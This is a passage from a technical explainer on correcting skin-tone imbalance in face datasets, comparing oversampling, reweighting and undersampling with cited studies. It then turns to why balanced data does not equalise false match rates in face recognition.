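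The difference is in how much individual steps vary around that average. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, work it out for two groups. Write a for the rare group's target share, f for its actual share, r and c for the gradients of rare and common images, and m for the average gradient. If each step uses one image and the gradients are single numbers, the variance is

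oversampling: a × r² + (1 − a) × c² − m²

reweighting: (a²/f) × r² + ((1 − a)²/(1 − f)) × c² − m²

When a is 0.1 and f is 0.005, the coefficient of r² is 0.1 for oversampling and 2 for reweighting. Most reweighted batches contain no rare image, but occasionally one has a single dark face that counts twenty times. If that photograph is blurred or mislabeled, the model takes a large step in a bad direction. With oversampling, each batch has about six rare images, which share the influence.

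An and colleagues illustrate this with a simple function that has two low points, one slightly lower than the other. Training should settle in the lower one. When the two groups should count almost equally but one supplies only 0.5 percent of the data, their formulas imply that reweighting stays at the lower point only if the learning rate (the size of each step) is below about 0.02, while oversampling does so at rates up to about 2. These limits won't carry over to a network with millions of settings, but the problem also occurs on faces. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) rejected weighted losses for CelebA because the very large weights destabilised training, and discarded images from the common groups instead.

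Undersampling discards images of the more common skin tones. To reach 10 percent in the example, the engineer keeps the 800 rare images and 7,200 of the others, and discards 152,000. With unlimited data, this would produce the same model as the other two methods. With CelebA, it loses 95 percent of the photographs but can keep most of the people. The training set shows about 8,000 celebrities, so the engineer can choose the 7,200 images to include one photograph each of about 90 percent of them.

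Randomly discarding images from a large group can also hurt a smaller group within it. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found this in the Waterbirds dataset, as they report in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*. When they cut the number of land birds to match the number of water birds, they also lost most of the few land birds photographed over water, and accuracy on the worst-performing group fell. Cutting light-skinned faces at random could similarly reduce accuracy on light-skinned people who are old or have a rare hairstyle.

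### The effective number of samples

The most obvious weight is one divided by the size of the group, which makes all groups count equally. Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, argue that this often gives rare groups too much weight. Pictures within a group overlap in what they show, so the ten-thousandth adds less information than the tenth, and a group with 199 times as many pictures as another is not 199 times as informative.

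They suppose that a group contains M distinct prototypes and that every new picture either repeats one already in the data or adds a new one. The expected number of different prototypes among n pictures is then

E = (1 − βⁿ) / (1 − β), with β = (M − 1)/M

and each picture gets a weight proportional to 1/E. If β is 0, all pictures have the same weight. As β approaches 1, the weights approach one divided by the group's size. Cui and colleagues designed the formula for classes, such as species of animal, but it works the same way for skin-tone groups. For 800 rare and 159,200 other images, it gives:

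| β | Distinct prototypes, M | Weight of a rare image relative to another | Rare group's share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1.8 | 0.9% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 13 | 6% |
| 0.99999 | 100,000 | 100 | 33% |
| approaching 1 | unlimited | 199 | 50% |

Choosing β therefore also sets the target share, and small changes in it matter a lot. Cui and colleagues tried values from 0.9 to 0.9999 on small pictures of objects, with up to 200 times as many in the largest class as in the smallest. With ten classes, 0.9999 worked best and lowered the error rate from 34.3 to 31.1 percent at the most extreme imbalance. With a hundred classes, the same value raised it from 65.2 to 74.5 percent, while 0.9, the best value, lowered it to 63.8. The smallest of the hundred classes had only two or three pictures, so a large weight mostly amplified the peculiarities of those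 pictures.

The formula also ignores identity, so it gives 800 photographs of 40 people the same weight as 800 photographs of 800 people.

### Which groups to balance

Oversampling by skin tone alone preserves whatever mix the rare group already has. If 700 of the 800 rare images show men and 100 show women, a target of 10 percent produces 14,000 draws of dark-skinned men per epoch and 2,000 of dark-skinned women. Making the two equal requires drawing each picture of a man about 11 times and each picture of a woman 80 times. Splitting the group this way fixes the proportions but puts much more weight on very few faces, since the 100 pictures may show only five women.

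The distribution of labels within the rare group also matters. Suppose 30 percent of the group's images show a smile, compared with 50 percent of all images. A model can then lower its loss slightly by predicting "not smiling" more often for dark faces. Oversampling by tone alone makes this shortcut lower the loss more, because the group now counts for more of the total.

A common remedy weights each combination of tone and label by

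(its share of the data if tone and label were unrelated) ÷ (its actual share)

In the example, smiling rare images get a weight of 0.0025/0.0015, or 1.67, and unsmiling ones get 0.0025/0.0035, or 0.71. These weights remove the link between tone and smiling, but the group stays just as scarce because its total weight, 240 × 1.67 + 560 × 0.71, is still about 800. To make the group count for 10 percent, an engineer must also multiply these weights by 20.

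Breaking the link has a drawback when the label is more common in the rare group. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) found that, with a simple statistical classifier, reweighting raised the share of positive predictions for groups where the outcome was less common and lowered it for groups where the outcome was more common. The drop was largest in small groups. If dark-skinned people smiled more often than others in the photographs, such weights could make the model miss some of their smiles.

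In *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025), one network's accuracy gap between skin-tone groups grew from 8.1 to 11.2 points when the researchers used six groups instead of three. Some of the increase may be a real problem that the broader groups hid, and some may be chance.

### Weighting along a continuous scale

One can avoid group borders altogether by giving each image a weight that depends on how rare its measured skin tone is. Paxton, Dehghani and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting*, did this with ITA on close-up photographs of skin. They measured how far each image's spread of ITA values was from the typical one in the training set, estimated how common each distance was (its density), and set

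weight = 1 − (density − lowest density) / (highest density − lowest density)

This has two drawbacks for rare dark tones. An unusually pale image can be as far from the typical one as an unusually dark image, so both get large weights. The formula also barely distinguishes rare tones from very rare ones. If the lowest density is near zero, a tone at 10 percent of the peak density gets a weight of 0.9 and one at 1 percent gets 0.99, although the second is ten times rarer. Weighting by the inverse of the density would give the second tone ten times the weight of the first.

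Paxton and colleagues report that their weights reduced the differences in accuracy between skin types for most of the distance measures they tried. But their results table lists only 12 images of type V and 4 of type VI. When they reweighted by category instead, one network's correct answers on the four type VI images rose from one to three, and another's fell from two to one, changes too small to support any conclusion about very dark skin.

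Any error in measuring skin tone also distorts continuous weights. *CAMEO* (2026), another study of skin conditions, stopped grouping its images by ITA after a manual check showed that many in the "Dark" group were dark because of shadows, hair or the lesion itself. On CelebA, weights from ITA would favour badly lit photographs of light-skinned people. Using each person's median tone should reduce this.

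### A face detector that finds its own rare faces

The face detector that Amini and colleagues trained on CelebA finds unusual faces with a network called a variational autoencoder:

1. An encoder turns each image into a detection score, which is its estimate of whether the image contains a face, and a list of numbers called latent variables that summarise how it looks.
2. A decoder tries to rebuild the image from those numbers. The network minimises a weighted sum of three losses: the detection error, the difference between the original and rebuilt images, and a penalty that keeps the latent variables close to a standard bell curve.
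3. At every epoch, the program passes all the faces through the encoder and makes a histogram of each latent variable.
4. It then draws faces for training with a probability W that is higher for faces with rare values:

W(x) ∝ ∏ᵢ 1 / (Qᵢ(x) + α)

Here Qᵢ(x) is the share of faces in the same histogram bar as face x for latent variable i, and ∏ means the product of the fractions for all the latent variables. Images without faces train only the detection part, since their variety doesn't matter here.

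The constant α limits how strongly the method favours rare faces, and a very large α brings back ordinary sampling. Suppose one bar of a single latent variable holds 30 percent of faces and another holds 0.5 percent. When α is 0.1, a face in the rare bar is about 4 times as likely to be drawn as one in the common bar (0.4/0.105). When α is 0.001, it is about 50 times as likely. Because the fractions for different variables multiply, a face that is rare in two ways can be 2,500 times as likely at that setting as a face that is common in both.

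The training data contained about 160,000 CelebA faces and as many pictures of other things. In the resampled batch that the paper shows, the faces had an average probability of about 0.0001 each. That is 16 times what they would have if all faces were equally likely, so the method's strength is similar to that of the 20-draws example. Amini and colleagues trained for 50 epochs, repeated this five times, and tested four values of α on the parliamentarians' portraits:

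| Setting | Variance between the four groups | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard detector | 28.84 | 95.13% |
| α = 0.1 | 25.43 | 95.84% |
| α = 0.05 | 18.08 | 96.47% |
| α = 0.01 | 9.49 | 97.13% |
| α = 0.001 | 9.43 | 97.36% |

The share of missed faces fell by almost half, from 4.9 to 2.6 percent, with nearly all of the improvement reached by α = 0.01. The standard detector had no decoder, so the change from the first row of the table to the second could partly reflect the added task of rebuilding images. The other four rows differ only in how strongly the program resampled. Variance fell from 25.43 to 9.43 across them, which is good evidence that the resampling itself helped.

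The paper shows the gain for darker-skinned men only in a bar chart without numbers, but it can be estimated roughly from the averages and variances. If all the other groups had been equally accurate and only these men had lagged, resampling would have raised the men's accuracy from about 86 percent to about 92 percent. The true numbers will differ somewhat because the other groups were not exactly equal.

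The test measures only missed faces. Every portrait contains a face, and the program counted a success if the detector classified any patch of the picture as a face, so a detector that did this too readily would also score well. The paper does track accuracy on a validation set that includes pictures without faces, but not separately by skin tone.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from sampling dark skin more often. When Amini and colleagues changed one latent variable at a time, the rebuilt face changed in skin colour, hair, gender or the direction it was facing. The network did pick up skin colour, then, but the method doesn't require it to. The latent variables have to help rebuild the pixels, and a shadow can darken as many pixels as dark skin does. Because each latent variable has its own histogram, the method also misses rare combinations. If dark skin and female faces are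 each fairly common in the data, dark-skinned women get little extra weight even if there are very few of them. A comparison with ordinary oversampling on labelled skin tones would have helped to settle this, but the paper has none.

Derman (2021), in *Dataset Bias Mitigation Through Analysis of CNN Training Scores*, compared the method with a simpler one for gender classification. A trained network scored its own 47,009 training images, and Derman added three flipped or cropped copies of each of the 3,437 images whose score was more than 0.15 from the right answer. The test used 604 to 718 CelebAMask-HQ faces from each of four groups, defined by gender and light or dark skin. Derman reports less bias between the groups, but the new system also had an extra classifier on top, which may explain part of the change.

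But difficult images don't always come from rare groups. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) trained a small network to find weights that would balance CelebA's four groups by hair colour and gender, using only a model's predictions and the correct hair labels, but the network failed to find them. Anyone who wants a particular skin tone to make up 10 percent of the draws will probably have to label the images for skin tone.

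### Comparisons with other methods on CelebA

Researchers have compared oversampling with other methods on CelebA mostly for gender, which the dataset labels. In *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) trained a network on 39 attributes and evaluated it on 34 of them. On average, 80 percent of the images with an attribute showed the same gender. They measured mean average precision, which is high if the model ranks images with an attribute above those without it, and weighted it so that men and women with each attribute counted equally.

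| Method | Weighted mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.7% |
| Training the network to hide gender | 71.9% |
| Separate output layers for men and women | 76.3% |
| Oversampling | 77.6% |

Oversampling performed best, and it also most reduced the model's tendency to exaggerate the link between gender and attributes. Wang and colleagues had expected this, because pictures of men and women are fairly similar inputs for a network, the imbalance is mild and the dataset is large. In their tests on pictures of objects, oversampling scored below standard training when the rare pictures came from a different collection and the network overfitted to the few pictures being repeated. A skin tone that makes up 0.5 percent of a dataset is much closer to that case than to a minority of 20 percent.

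The CelebA figures also seem to come from a single training run, so the 1.3-point lead over separate output layers may be partly chance. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) varied the optimiser, batch size and model size on CelebA, and each choice affected the fairness measures more than overall performance. A fair comparison needs the same tuning for every method and several runs of each.

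Later studies rank oversampling lower. *Bias Mimicking* (2022) predicted blond hair, black hair and smiling, with gender as the source of bias. It concluded that undersampling, which discards images, was enough on CelebA, and that oversampling did consistently worse. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), Hill, LaBonte and colleagues balanced CelebA's hair-and-gender groups by undersampling, oversampling and reweighting, and trained three networks with each method. Accuracy on the worst group fell sharply as training continued with oversampling and reweighting, but not with undersampling.

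These results conflict less with Wang and colleagues' than they appear to, because Wang and colleagues kept the epoch that did best on the validation set, so a collapse late in training would not have shown up in their score. LaBonte and colleagues found that well-tuned early stopping seems to prevent most of the collapse. They also tested a compromise that discards some common images and then oversamples the rare ones less heavily. On CelebA, this collapsed much less than oversampling but did not beat undersampling.

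Another option is to balance the data only for the last layer, as Kirichenko and colleagues did. Hill and colleagues trained networks with each sampling method, then retrained only the last layer on other images with equal numbers of blond and non-blond people. This brought even a badly collapsed network back to about the level of the best undersampled one. It worked because the new images were better balanced; retraining on images with the same imbalance as before brought no clear gain. For a rare skin tone, an engineer could train on all the common faces and undersample only for the last layer, if the rare group has enough people to set some aside.

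*Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation* (2026) tested these methods across ethnic groups on gaze estimation, which predicts where a person is looking from a picture of their face. Resampling and reweighting improved a fairness measure more often than the other methods did, but neither helped consistently. A method that narrowed a gap for one attribute or dataset often failed to do so for another.

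## When oversampling fails

Oversampling only changes how often a model trains on each image. The model can still memorise those images, and oversampling can't add people, correct a wrong label or supply a feature that the model never computes. Each limit causes a different kind of failure, and one accuracy figure is rarely enough to distinguish these failures.

### The model memorises the repeated images

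Drawing a dark face 20 times as often gives it 20 times the influence on the model's parameters, but only while the model still has something to learn from it. To test how long such influence lasts, Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 pictures and multiplied the loss on one animal by fractions as small as 1/256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test pictures the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, the effect had vanished for most of the weights. Networks trained with 17 different weightings agreed on a test picture 82 percent of the time on average, about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point (78 percent).

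Byrd and Lipton removed many of the pictures of one of two animals and weighted the loss to compensate. The network still labeled too many pictures as the other animal.

A simplified formula shows why weights wear off. Suppose an image lies at a distance m on the correct side of the boundary between two answers. Its loss is roughly e^(−s × m), where s is the overall size of the network's parameters. Once every training image is on the correct side, training can keep lowering the loss by increasing s, without moving the boundary. If the image has a weight w, then

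w × e^(−s × m) = e^(−s × (m − ln(w)/s))

A weight of 20 therefore has the same effect as moving the image 3/s closer to the boundary, which is a large shift when s is 1 but a tiny one when s is 100. Eventually, the boundary depends on where the images lie, not on how often the program draws them. Mathematicians had proved this for simple linear networks, and Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later developed a theory for deep networks in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

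The formula also fits what Byrd and Lipton found when they tried to restore the effect of weighting. A penalty on large parameters, which keeps s from growing, restored some of it. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training but doesn't limit s, did not. But with the penalty, the effect of a weight of 20 depends on how strong the penalty is.

These experiments used weighted losses and pictures of animals, and they ran for 1,000 epochs, which is very long. A language model that developers usually fine-tune for three or four epochs needed more than 100 before its predictions settled. An engineer who stops training early may never see the effect of the weights fade.

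In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found the same problem on CelebA. They again used the blond-hair task, training networks of different sizes with the four groups weighted to count equally. The smallest network misclassified 12.4 percent of its worst group's training images and 25.6 percent of the test images. The largest made no errors on the training images but misclassified more than 60 percent of the worst group's test images, although average accuracy improved with size.

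Undersampling reversed the pattern. A large network trained on 3.4 percent of the images, with equal numbers from all four groups, had a worst-group error of 15.1 percent. Its average error was 11.1 percent, about the same as the small reweighted network's 11.3 percent.

Sagawa and colleagues suggest that oversampling can fail because large networks tend towards the solution that requires the least memorising. Suppose a shortcut gives the right label for 990 of 1,000 training images, while the real feature is unclear in 5 percent of them. A network has to memorise 10 exceptions if it uses the shortcut and 50 if it uses the real feature, so training favours the shortcut. Oversampling the 10 exceptions doesn't change these numbers, because a repeated image only has to be memorised once. But if the engineer keeps only 10 of the 990 images that fit the shortcut, the shortcut still has 10 exceptions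 and the real feature has about one.

In simulations, larger networks no longer did worse on the rare groups when all groups were the same size or when the shortcut was removed. The harm therefore depends on a useful shortcut, so for skin tone it should be milder when predicting "Smiling" than when predicting "Attractive".

One sign of memorisation is nearly perfect training accuracy on a rare group but much lower accuracy on new people from that group. In their Group DRO study, Sagawa and colleagues reported 99.9 percent training accuracy and 41.1 percent test accuracy for blond men. Another sign is test accuracy that peaks early and then falls during training.

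### Why simple balancing still does well in some tests

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) judged balancing much more favourably in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They compared methods on CelebA's blond-hair task, Waterbirds and two text datasets. For each method they tried 50 combinations of settings, ran each five times, and kept the combination and epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set. They then measured how much worst-group accuracy fell, averaged over the four datasets, when they trained without early stopping or strong regularisation, or chose models by average accuracy instead.

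| Method | Worst group, CelebA | Change without early stopping or strong regularisation | Change when choosing by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 79.7% | −9.4 points | −15.6 points |
| Oversampling | 84.3% | −12.0 points | −17.2 points |
| Undersampling | 85.6% | −1.5 points | −10.4 points |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | −10.3 points | −14.9 points |

The last two columns largely explain why these results differ from the earlier ones. Byrd and Lipton describe networks that have fitted all their training images. The best oversampled networks on CelebA never reached that point, because they used a very small learning rate and a strong penalty on large parameters, and stopped after about 6 of 60 epochs. Under those conditions, the extra draws still affect what the network learns. Without those settings, oversampling lost more accuracy than any other method in the table.

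Idrissi and colleagues also suggest that stopping early makes oversampling a kind of undersampling, since the network has seen all the rare images but only some of the common ones. That probably isn't the main reason on CelebA, because six epochs of balanced sampling would draw about 97 percent of the images of dark-haired people at least once.

Careful tuning seems to matter more than balancing here. Standard training reached 79.7 percent, compared with 41.1 percent in the Group DRO study, without changing how often it drew each group. The other three methods' results on CelebA are too close to rank, especially with only 180 blond men in the test set.

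Choosing a model is difficult for a rare skin tone because the validation set may include only five people from the group. Fifty combinations of settings, each trained for 60 epochs, give 3,000 models to choose from, and the one that scores best on five people may do so by chance. Choosing by average accuracy doesn't solve this problem, as the table shows. Undersampling is safer here because it depends least on choosing the right stopping point and regularisation.

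On one of the text datasets, the shortcut was a negation word such as "never", which appears in only about 7 percent of examples. Oversampling raised worst-group accuracy there from 67.6 to 69.6 percent, while Group DRO reached 78.0 percent. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that simple balancing might only work when the shortcut covers most of the data. A shortcut based on a rare skin tone would cover very little of it.

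Oversampling can still help even when other remedies do better. In *Supplementary Material for Bias Mimicking*, Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer removed images from CelebA until smiling was linked to gender, then trained a model with each method for the same number of steps. On images that went against the link, standard training scored 84.3 percent, oversampling 91.5, undersampling 92.1 and reweighting 92.4. When they say oversampling does consistently worse, they are comparing it with other remedies; it still scored 7.2 points higher than standard training.

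### The repeated people are too few and too alike

If none of the 40 dark-skinned people in the training set wears glasses, no amount of oversampling will add a dark-skinned person with glasses. Head angles and lighting conditions missing from the group's pictures will stay missing too. If most of those pictures come from a few premieres, oversampling mainly adds more faces lit by a camera flash.

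The glasses test by Jo and colleagues, in which the blond men wore glasses only at test time, shows how far accuracy can fall. Besides Group DRO and last-layer retraining, they tested two other methods that use group labels. LISA, which blends pairs of training images, fell from 89.3 percent worst-group accuracy on the ordinary test to 60.6. PDE, which starts from a small balanced set and gradually adds the rest, fell from 91.0, the best score on the ordinary test, to 56.3. PDE's average accuracy only fell from 92.0 to 91.6 percent, so the average alone would not have revealed the failure.

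The size of the drop depends on how much the test cases differ from the training cases. In one version of Waterbirds, the water birds on land were all waterfowl, such as mallards, in training and all seabirds, such as gulls, in the test. LISA lost about 10 points and PDE about 6, much less than with the glasses. None of these methods is plain oversampling, but oversampling uses the same pictures and has no better source of variety.

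Jo and colleagues' own method is meant to make up for the missing variety. For each training image, it changes the features just before the last layer in the direction that most increases the loss, then trains on the changed version. The maximum size of the change is proportional to 1/√n for a group of n images, so it would be 14 times as large for a group of 800 images as for a group of 159,200. The method still scored only 72.1 percent on blond men with glasses, 18 points below its score on the ordinary test.

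A test set can also be too narrow. Researchers have used CelebA to test whether a model can recognise heavy make-up on men, but Qraitem and colleagues found that those scores came from just nine test images. In four, they could not tell whether the man was wearing heavy make-up. Three of the other five showed the same person, so the usable images showed at most three people.

An engineer can look for this failure by splitting the rare group's results by person and by condition, such as glasses, lighting and head angle. Many combinations of person and condition will have no training images, so oversampling has nothing to repeat for them.

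### The extra draws go to the wrong images

If only 29 percent of the images marked as rare show the group, as in the earlier miscounting example, an engineer who aims for 10 percent of the draws would give the group about 3 percent. That is still six times its natural share, and the content of the wrongly marked images may be a bigger problem than the dilution. If they are mostly underexposed pictures of light-skinned people, much of the model's extra training is on dim photographs.

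The same labels can then hide the failure. Suppose a model is right on 75 percent of people who really have the rare tone and 95 percent of everyone else. A test group with the same mix of right and wrong labels would score

0.29 × 75 + 0.71 × 95 ≈ 89 percent

so a gap of 20 points would look like one of about 6.

The Waterbirds dataset gives some idea of how much wrong labels can lower accuracy. It originally had three land species, including the western meadowlark, labeled as water birds. After Jo and colleagues corrected the labels, Group DRO's accuracy on the worst group rose from 90.6 to 94.1 percent. Some of that gain may come from more accurate test labels rather than better training.

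Wrong attribute labels do similar damage when an engineer balances combinations of attribute and group. Qraitem and colleagues showed three annotators 200 pairs of CelebA pictures and asked which person was wearing heavy make-up. The annotators disagreed with CelebA's labels 32.3 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. A man without make-up whom CelebA labels as wearing heavy make-up falls into one of the dataset's smallest groups, so balancing repeats his picture far more often than most.

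Looking through 100 of the most frequently drawn images takes less than 20 minutes. If many of them show someone outside the oversampled group, there is no point in tuning the sampling rate yet.

### The gap closes because the better-served group gets worse

A gap between two groups can shrink without the worse-served group gaining anything. Philosophers and lawyers call this levelling down. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, looked for it in several fairness methods on CelebA, with men and women as the two groups. The fairness measure was

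gap = | share of positives found in group A − share of positives found in group B |

where a positive is an image that really has the attribute, for instance a smile. These are their results for oversampling, which their table calls weighting, averaged over 13 attributes:

| Measure | Standard training | Oversampling |
|---|---|---|
| Positives found, better-served group | 72.3% | 67.4% |
| Positives found, worse-served group | 57.1% | 59.7% |
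| Gap | 15.2 points | 7.7 points |
| Accuracy, better group | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| Accuracy, worse group | 89.5% | 89.1% |

The gap halved, but about two-thirds of the change came from the model missing more positives in the better-served group. Accuracy fell slightly in both rows, so the extra positives in the worse-served group probably came with extra false alarms.

I would not call this pure levelling down, since the model found more of the positives in the worse-served group, and accuracy changes of less than half a point could be chance. Other methods reduced accuracy more. For example, a penalty that pushed the two groups' scores together cut the gap from 12.5 to 3.8 points, but accuracy in the worse group fell from 90.1 to 87.9 percent.

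Zietlow and colleagues trace the problem to the network fitting its training data perfectly, which is also why weights lose their effect. Many fairness methods try to equalise errors during training, but a large network makes almost no errors on its training images in any group, so there is nothing to equalise. The gap appears only on images of new people and depends on how well the network generalises to each group. A model that guesses at random has no gap, so almost anything that makes a model worse can make it look fairer.

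One remedy is to create new training faces for the group with the worst results. A program uses an image generator to turn each face into a list of numbers, then blends the lists from several similar faces with the same label to make a new face. During training, it keeps checking which group has the lowest accuracy on held-out images and adds more blended faces from that group.

With men and women as the groups, accuracy in the worse group rose only from 90.1 to 90.4 percent. With four groups, defined by gender and the attribute itself, accuracy in the worst group rose from 61.7 to 68.1 percent, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4 to 85.8 percent. Blending faces without targeting the worst group reached only 61.8 percent, so the targeting was essential. It is less clear whether the blending was essential, because the comparison did not test targeting the worst group with ordinary copies.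 If a group had only five held-out people, chance would often determine whether it was identified as the worst.

Zietlow and colleagues advise judging a model by the accuracy of its worst group instead of by the gap between groups. An engineer should also compare every group's results with those of the standard model. If the gap has closed but the rare group's errors have not fallen, oversampling has not helped that group.

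### A skin-tone classifier that collapsed despite balancing

Most of the evidence so far concerns hair, gender and birds, but Matias and colleagues built a simple colour-based classifier in which the rare groups are skin tones. The classifier counts how often each range of colour occurs in the skin and passes the counts to a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote. Even with class balancing, its predictions collapsed towards common tones, especially tones 2 and 7 on the Monk scale.

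Matias and colleagues attribute the failure to the features. Colour counts depend on both skin and lighting, so a very dark face under a bright lamp can produce the same counts as a medium-brown face in the shade. Balancing the data can change which skin tone the classifier predicts for those counts, but it cannot help the classifier tell the two faces apart.

That explains the errors better than it explains the collapse, since a balanced classifier with poor features should spread its predictions over all ten tones. The random forest may contribute to the collapse. If its trees keep splitting until each final branch holds a single tone, the weights no longer affect that branch's prediction. A new face then gets the tone of the training faces nearest to it, most of which have common tones. This would be another form of the memorisation that Byrd and Lipton saw in neural networks, but the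 paper does not test it.

The pictures contained more information than the colour counts captured. A neural network given the same skin cut-outs had a balanced accuracy of 40.9 percent on new people, compared with 33.1 percent for the simple classifier.

### Signs to check

- **Training and test accuracy for the rare group.** If the model is nearly perfect on the training people and poor on new ones, it has memorised them or they are too alike. Stopping earlier, stronger regularisation or undersampling may help with memorisation, but a lack of variety calls for more people. If accuracy is poor on both, wrong labels or weak features are more likely.
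- **Accuracy of every other group.** Compare each one with the standard model, and count misses and false alarms separately. Include combined groups, such as older women with light skin, which may have lost images or draws.
- **Results by person.** With only 50 people in the group, divide them into five sets of ten and train five times, leaving out a different set each time. Every person then gets a test by a model that has never seen them. An accuracy of 90 percent means one thing if the errors are spread over all 50 people and another if the model fails on the same five every time.

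## Why balanced training data does not equalise face recognition

A passport gate has to tell apart two dark-skinned travellers who were both absent from its training data. Oversampling only repeats photographs of other people, which do not show how these two differ. Researchers have also tried training on equal numbers of people from each group, for race and for gender, but the errors stayed unequal.

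### How a recognition model learns

Training starts as ordinary classification, with each identity as a label. The network turns every photograph into a list of numbers called an embedding. A final layer stores another list, the class centre, for each person, so a training set of 8,000 people has 8,000 centres. The network predicts the person whose centre points in the direction closest to that of the embedding.

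Most current systems use a margin-based loss, which demands more than a right guess. The best known is ArcFace. Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, give its loss for a photograph of person y as

L = −log [ e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) / ( e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ e^(s·cos θ_c) ) ]

Here θ_y is the angle between the embedding and the right centre, θ_c is the angle to the centre of another person c, and the sum runs over all other people. The margin m makes the right centre look further away than it is, and s controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences. Linghu and colleagues set m to 0.5 radians, about 29°, and s to 64.

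Suppose a photograph is 50° from its own centre and 75° from the nearest wrong one. The model identifies the person correctly, and without a margin the loss would be almost zero. With the margin, the loss treats the right centre as 79° away, further than the wrong one, and comes to about 4. Training therefore keeps moving the photograph towards its own centre and away from the others until there is a wide gap between people.

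Developers then discard the class centres, because the people at the gate have none. The system compares two embeddings directly, usually by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. ArcFace training compares photographs only with the centres of people in the training set, so developers rely on the network having learned features that separate people in general.

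### Why repeating 50 people leaves strangers crowded together

If 50 of the 8,000 people in the training data have a rare skin tone, they make up 0.6 percent of the total, but the pairs they form among themselves are only 1,225 of the 32 million possible pairs, or 0.004 percent. Only those 1,225 pairs train the network to tell two people from the group apart. Drawing their photographs 20 times as often repeats the same pairs, while adding 50 new people from the group would raise the number of pairs to 4,950.

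The network can also remove most of the loss without learning such differences. More than 99 percent of the wrong centres that a dark face must be kept away from belong to people with other skin tones, so moving all dark faces to one region of the embedding separates them from nearly all of those centres. Within that region, six yes-or-no features, such as a beard or a high forehead, can in principle distinguish the 50 people, while ten million travellers would need at least 24. The network will probably place dark-skinned people who were not in the training data in the same region, and it may place two of them close together because it has few features for separating them.

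This account fits some measurements, though none of them concerns a rare skin tone. Albiero, K.S. and colleagues (2020) found in *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* that similarity scores tend to be higher between different women than between different men, and lower between photographs of the same woman than between photographs of the same man. Both differences make women harder to recognise, and a gap remained after training on equal numbers of men and women. Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) found in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* that embeddings of white faces were generally the most spread out.

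Unlike copies, new photographs of the same people give the network new information. Gwilliam and colleagues started with 2,500 people from each of four race groups and 10 photographs of each person. They then added 12,500 photographs to one group, either as five more of each existing person or as ten each of 1,250 new people. Adding photographs of existing people helped more than adding new people in all but one combination of training and test group. The original 2,500 people presumably already gave the network a fair range of faces, but too few examples of how one face varies. With only 50 people, adding new people could easily help more.

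Repeating photographs can reduce accuracy. In *A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification*, Cherepanova, Reich and colleagues (2022) trained recognition networks on CelebA and sampled every person equally often, a common practice that repeats the photographs of people who have few. In one test, they used equal numbers of men and women but only about 3.5 photographs per woman, compared with 14 per man. A large network correctly identified women in a gallery 75.3 percent of the time, down from 88.8 percent when men and women had equal numbers of photographs. Accuracy for women was 88.6 percent when the same total number of photographs of women came from 793 women with 18 each.

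When Cherepanova and colleagues stopped sampling each person equally often, having few photographs per woman mostly did no more harm than having few women, except in the same large network trained with ArcFace. They conclude that sampling people equally often does not help when some have far fewer photographs than others.

### How a small shift becomes a large gap

Crowding matters because recognition systems are set to very low false match rates. Suppose scores between strangers from a common group follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. A threshold of 0.4 is four standard deviations above the mean, so about 3 in 100,000 pairs of strangers score high enough to match. If crowding raises the mean to 0.05 in a rare group, the threshold is 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the false match rate is about 23 in 100,000, about seven times as high.

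Making the system stricter lowers both rates but widens the ratio between them:

| Threshold | False matches per 100,000, common group | False matches per 100,000, rare group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 135 | 621 | 4.6 |
| 0.4 | 3.2 | 23 | 7.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 12 |

A wider spread has a similar effect. If the rare group's mean stayed at 0 but its standard deviation were 0.11 instead of 0.1, its false match rate at a threshold of 0.4 would be about 14 in 100,000. Real scores don't follow a bell curve exactly, especially in the tail, so these figures only illustrate how sensitive the false match rate is to the mean and spread.

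Giving the rare group its own threshold of 0.45 would bring its false match rate back to 3 in 100,000. But if similarity scores for two photographs of the same person have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the group's false non-match rate would rise from 2.3 to 6.7 percent. The system would also have to know which group each traveller belongs to.

Many studies choose the best threshold for each group and report accuracy, which can hide differences in false match rates at a single threshold. Linghu and colleagues measured those differences with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all groups have the same rate and 1 if every false match falls on one group. They trained a smaller and a larger network with ArcFace on the same race-balanced data. With separate thresholds, the larger network's accuracy varied less between groups, with a standard deviation of 0.67 points compared with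 0.93 for the smaller network. At a single threshold, however, the larger network's false matches were less equally distributed on all three test sets. On Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW), its Gini coefficient was 0.64, compared with 0.44 for the smaller network.

### Training on one race and on mixtures of four

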